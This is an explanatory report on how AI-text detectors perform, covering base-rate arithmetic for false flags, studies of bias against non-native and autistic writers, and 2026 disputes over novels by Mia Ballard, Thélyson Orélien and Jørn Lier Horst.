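The mixed class addresses a common confusion about detector scores. A result of "50% AI" could mean certainty that a model wrote half the text, or uncertainty about whether a model wrote all of it. Adam and colleagues therefore keep the detector's confidence separate from the share of machine-written text.

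The report doesn't show whether sentence rhythm still matters. The company keeps the network's design secret, and a network that reads whole texts could learn to use variation in sentence length if that helped. One feature highlights the sentences that most affect a result, but it doesn't show why they affect it.

Trained detectors can also learn accidental cues. In one collection that Adam and colleagues examined, the human texts were all in lower case with extra spaces around the punctuation, so a network could have scored well by using the spaces as a cue. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, found a similar problem in a detector they had trained for Czech. It correctly classed 72% of a set of schoolchildren's essays as human, but only 42% after the researchers replaced a special space character in the essays with an ordinary space.

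GPTZero tested its own detector on five kinds of text, including essays and creative writing, using 1,000 human texts and 1,000 texts by four recent models for each kind. The detector caught at least 97% of the machine texts in every test and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the human ones. Binoculars, which relies on two older models' predictions, did far worse. With false positives limited to 1%, it caught 22% of the machine-written creative texts and 2% of the machine-written paper reviews. Adam and colleagues attribute such failures to the age of the scoring models, which predict text differently from newer commercial models.

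In these tests, a company compared its own product with its rivals' products. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that results on familiar kinds of text are too optimistic, and that without a shared benchmark companies can choose tests on which their products do well. On its home page, the company tells users not to punish anyone on the basis of a result or treat the result as final.

### How many flags are wrong

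A single marker such as sentence-length variation is much weaker than a trained detector. Suppose such a marker catches 70% of machine texts and wrongly flags 15% of human ones, and a school applies it to 1,000 texts, 100 of them machine-written. It flags 70 machine texts and 135 human ones, so only 34% of the 205 flagged texts are machine-written.

The marker's error rates stay the same in every row of the next table, and only the number of machine texts changes.

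| Machine texts among 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 147 | 9% |
| 100 | 70 | 135 | 34% |
| 200 | 140 | 120 | 54% |
| 500 | 350 | 75 | 82% |

A school rarely knows which row applies to it. With 100 machine texts and 900 human texts, the marker would have to flag no more than seven of the human texts, a false-positive rate of about 0.8%, for at least nine in ten of its flags to be correct.

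Testing a second text by the same person may help less than it seems to. If the marker's mistakes were independent, 49 of 100 people who used a model for both texts would get two flags, and so would about 20 of 900 who wrote both themselves. About 71% of the people with two flags would then have used a model. But a person who naturally writes even sentences will probably write them again, so flags on several essays may repeat the same mistake. In the extreme case, where the marker flags the same people every time, the second test adds nothing and the share who used a model stays at 34%.

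An average false-positive rate also doesn't show which writers are falsely flagged. Suppose 100 of the 900 honest writers are working in a second language and the marker flags 61 of them. If there are still 135 false flags in total, only 74 of the other 800 writers are flagged, a rate of about 9%.

### Who gets flagged

The figure of 61 in that example comes from the best-known study of the problem, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). They ran seven detectors on essays written for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and on essays by American eighth-graders. Al Ali and colleagues later ran a commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same essays and on Czech ones. Chambers and Kelley compared posts from 13 Reddit forums about autism with posts from 12 general forums.

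| Texts | Detector | Flagged as machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| 91 TOEFL essays by Chinese students | Average of seven, 2023 | 61% |
| 88 American eighth-graders' essays | Average of the same seven | 5% |
| The same TOEFL essays | Plagramme | 23% |
| The same American essays | Plagramme | 0% |
| Czech essays by non-native speakers | Plagramme | 2% |
| Czech essays by native schoolchildren | Plagramme | 1% |
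| Autism-forum posts, cut to 300 words | OpenAI's 2019 detector | 1.7% |
| General-forum posts, cut to 300 words | OpenAI's 2019 detector | 1.2% |

In the 2023 study, all seven detectors flagged the same 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and 89 were flagged by at least one. The 18 essays had lower perplexity than the rest, which suggested that the detectors flagged them for their plain, predictable English. To test this, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT give the TOEFL essays a more native-sounding vocabulary, and the average share flagged fell from 61% to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the share rose from 5% to 57%.

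The experiment is good evidence that word choice affected those detectors. It is weaker evidence about non-native writers in general, because the two sets of essays also differed in the writers' ages and in the task. Liang and colleagues describe their samples as small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2. The researchers measured how predictable the essays were, not how much sentence length or predictability varied within them, so the study isn't direct evidence that burstiness scores harm non-native writers.

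Al Ali and colleagues found that Czech essays by non-native speakers were less predictable than essays by native schoolchildren, so non-native writing is not more predictable in every language. Average surprisal, which they call entropy, was 3.48 for the non-native speakers and 3.19 for the schoolchildren. A limited vocabulary makes a text more predictable, but spelling and grammar mistakes make it less so, and Czech word endings give learners many chances to make mistakes. None of the three detectors they tested was consistently biased against non-native writers.

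Plagramme still flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. Its scores on these essays had almost no correlation with average surprisal, so predictability can't explain the remaining gap, and the researchers don't know what does. The drop from 61% to 23% may also overstate the progress, because Liang and colleagues published the essays in 2023 and any company could have used them since to correct its detector. GPTZero says it retrains its detector to keep false positives at 1% for people writing in English as a second language, but that is the company's own figure.

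The largest errors in the Czech study were on thesis abstracts. The researchers ran two detectors they had built on 1,655 abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The simpler detector flagged 80% of them as machine-written, and the neural network flagged 66%. Plagramme flagged 4% of a sample of 100. The researchers had trained their own detectors mostly on newspaper and magazine texts, which may be why the detectors misclassified so much formal academic prose.

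The study of autistic writing is the most useful of the three on sentence rhythm, because Chambers and Kelley measured burstiness as the coefficient of variation of sentence lengths. Burstiness was almost the same in both groups of posts, and slightly higher in the autism forums, even though descriptions of autistic writing as rigid and repetitive might suggest more even sentences. Burstiness also didn't predict the detector's score in either of the study's two tests. Perplexity predicted the score in the first test, but not in the second, in which every post had exactly 300 words.

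The detector nevertheless flagged the autism-forum posts more often than the comparison posts (1.9% against 1.5% in the first test, and 1.7% against 1.2% in the second). Their odds of being flagged were still 25% higher in the first test and 50% higher in the second after adjusting for burstiness, perplexity, date, and average word and sentence length. So something the researchers didn't measure must explain the gap. It could be vocabulary or subject matter, since the detector is a neural network that processes the words themselves and the autism forums share many topics. It could also be a difference in how many posts were actually machine-written.

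The gap is about five extra flags per 1,000 posts, and the detector was built in 2019 to recognise GPT-2. Forum membership is also a rough guide to who is autistic. The study therefore can't show how current detectors treat autistic writers, but it is evidence against attributing the difference to uniform sentence length.

People can also accuse a writer of using AI without running a detector. Chambers and Kelley mention a university admissions officer whose own list of signs of AI writing closely resembled clinical descriptions of autistic storytelling. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers reported that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers.

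### When the cues disappear

Style cues can also disappear from machine text. In the 2023 study, a second round of rewriting by ChatGPT cut the highest detection rate for 31 college application essays from 100% to 13% and made the essays less predictable. Newer detectors cope better with rewriting, though not perfectly. Adam and colleagues tested detectors on 1,000 machine texts that various programs had altered to avoid detection. GPTZero caught 93.5% of them, while its rivals Originality and Pangram caught 57% and 50%. They also cite research in which training a model further on a particular kind of writing made its text harder to detect, both for trained detectors and for those that use statistics such as perplexity.

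Changing the model can have the same effect. Plagramme missed 4% of the Czech texts by GPT-4o but 35% of those by Llama 3.1.

When machine text loses these cues, the remaining flags become less reliable. In the school example, suppose rewriting lowers the marker's catch rate from 70% to 30%. It still flags 135 human texts but only 30 machine ones, so the share of correct flags falls from 34% to 18%. People who want to hide their use of a model have a reason to change its style, but honest writers with even prose may not know that theirs could be flagged. In the TOEFL experiment, detectors flagged the students' own essays far less often after a chatbot had edited them.

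### *Shy Girl*

In 2026 detector scores also became evidence in several disputes over published novels. Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* before Hachette released it in Britain in November 2025, with an American edition to follow, according to The Blog Herald's *Hachette pulled a horror novel from release* (2026). By March 2026 many people on social media were claiming that AI had written most of it. Pangram estimated that about 78% of the text was AI-generated. Hachette cancelled the American edition and stopped selling the book in Britain, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED report.

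Ballard denies writing the book with AI. She says that an editor used AI to revise the self-published version, and that she is pursuing legal action. If she is right, Pangram's estimate of 78% could still be roughly correct, because detectors analyze wording and can't distinguish an author's use of AI from an editor's. Whether revision could account for that much depends on how heavily the editor rewrote the book.

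The only evidence in ifeng's account is the complaints on social media and Pangram's estimate. The account includes no measurement of sentence rhythm or list of plot contradictions. The novelist Andrea Bartz told WIRED that the case could start a witch hunt, because anyone can accuse anyone of using AI and the damage may be done before there is firm evidence.

### Thélyson Orélien and the Prix Goncourt

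An anonymous X account called "Balance ton Claude", roughly "Report your Claude", claimed that AI had written almost all of *C'était ça ou mourir*, a novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien. The novel was one of 16 on the first list for the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize. An analysis with Pangram then supported the claim. According to Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C’était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026), Pangram's developer had no doubt that the text contained AI writing, but acknowledged that the result was statistical and left some uncertainty. In September the Académie Goncourt removed the novel from its list, saying it was in all likelihood very largely the product of AI.

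Entangled Text, which sells AI writing software, reported in *Quebec publisher keeps Thélyson Orélien novel on sale* (2026) that Orélien denied using AI in the novel but admitted to plagiarism in a 2012 short story and a 2013 opinion piece. The admission may affect how much people trust Orélien, but those texts are about a decade older than ChatGPT and can't show who wrote the novel.

The Canadian publisher, Boréal, at first kept the book on sale. It ended its relationship with Orélien in October, after an outside analysis found AI-related traces in the metadata of some files (the information that software stores alongside a text). Boréal said that it couldn't establish exactly how AI had been used and that there might never be a definite answer, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026). In *Affaire Thélyson Orélien*, Chauvin (2026) wrote that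 the decision followed formal confirmation of AI use in the novel, but Boréal's reported position doesn't support a claim that strong. Metadata can show that a file went through a certain program, but not necessarily whether that program wrote a chapter or corrected its spelling. Orélien continued to insist on having written the book, as RTL reported in *Le livre a été écrit par moi* (2026).

The president of the Académie Goncourt, Philippe Claudel, defended its decision in an interview with RTL, *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026), citing the plagiarism and the agreement among detectors. Such agreement is good evidence if the detectors tend to make different mistakes, as Plagramme and the two home-made Czech detectors seemed to. But when Chambers and Kelley tried a second free detector, its scores matched those of OpenAI's detector to two decimal places. It was probably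 the same program under another name, in which case its results would add no further evidence.

In November the German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its edition, planned for spring 2027, over undisclosed use of AI, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026). The jury and the two publishers cited detector scores, file metadata, past plagiarism and a failure to disclose. None of them cited sentence rhythm or contradictions in the story.

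### Jørn Lier Horst

The Norwegian case differs from the other two because the author agrees that he used AI. In November the newspaper Aftenposten reported that Skrivera, a detector for Norwegian, had flagged six recent books by the crime writer Jørn Lier Horst. The score for *Den siste saken* (*The Last Case*) was 72.5%, according to Entangled Text's *A 72.5% AI score for Jørn Lier Horst's bestseller* (2026). Rettberg (2026), in *From action to static descriptions*, put the same novel through Pangram, which classed 34% of the text as AI. The two programs may define AI text differently, but a reader who saw only the first figure would get a very different idea of the book from one who saw only the second.

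Horst answered that he had written all his books himself and stood by every word. Gram (2026) reports in *Krimkongen skyter seg selv i foten* that Horst uses ChatGPT to research subjects such as landscape, vegetation, climate and building styles, and for language editing, much as he would use an editor. His publisher says he broke no rules.

Horst also says that Skrivera gave a score of 72% to the article he wrote in his own defence. He offers this as a reason to distrust the detector, and it would be a good one if he wrote the article without AI. But if he had ChatGPT edit the article, as he did with the novel, the score might correctly reflect that editing.

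Rettberg, who also co-wrote the study of GPT-4o-mini's stories about 236 countries, compared the novel with two earlier books in the series, both written well before ChatGPT. The main differences were that the novel had more description that doesn't advance the action and more of the clichés typical of AI stories. In the earlier books, readers learned about a setting through what the characters did there. None of these differences concerns sentence rhythm or the consistency of the plot.

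Comparing a writer with his own earlier work avoids many problems with group averages, because an author who has always written sentences of similar length would show no change. Rettberg's finding also fits Horst's account, since a writer who asks a chatbot about landscapes and buildings may well end up with more description of them. But three novels is a small sample, and a series can change for other reasons. The same comparison would be easy to make for sentence length, since a novel has thousands of sentences and a long-established author has many earlier novels.

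Such disputes can now affect public money as well as reputations. Norway's arts council buys copies of most new books for public libraries, and under new guidelines it will stop buying AI-generated novels unless the AI serves a particular artistic purpose. Entangled Text gives 2027 as the starting date. To apply the rule, someone must decide whether an edited novel such as Horst's counts as AI-generated, and the two detectors' figures, 72.5% and 34%, fall on opposite sides of 50%.

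### Proving that a person wrote a book

Writers who deny using AI have begun to offer evidence of how they worked. Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, whose agent reportedly dropped the novel *Wild Horse Country*, says drafts, handwritten notes and research show she wrote it, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. Several companies sell programs that record an author's typing and revisions for the same purpose. According to ifeng, Max Spero, the head of Pangram, objects that such a record can't rule out copying from a chatbot. Many authors also move between documents or dictate notes on a phone, so an honest author's record may have gaps.
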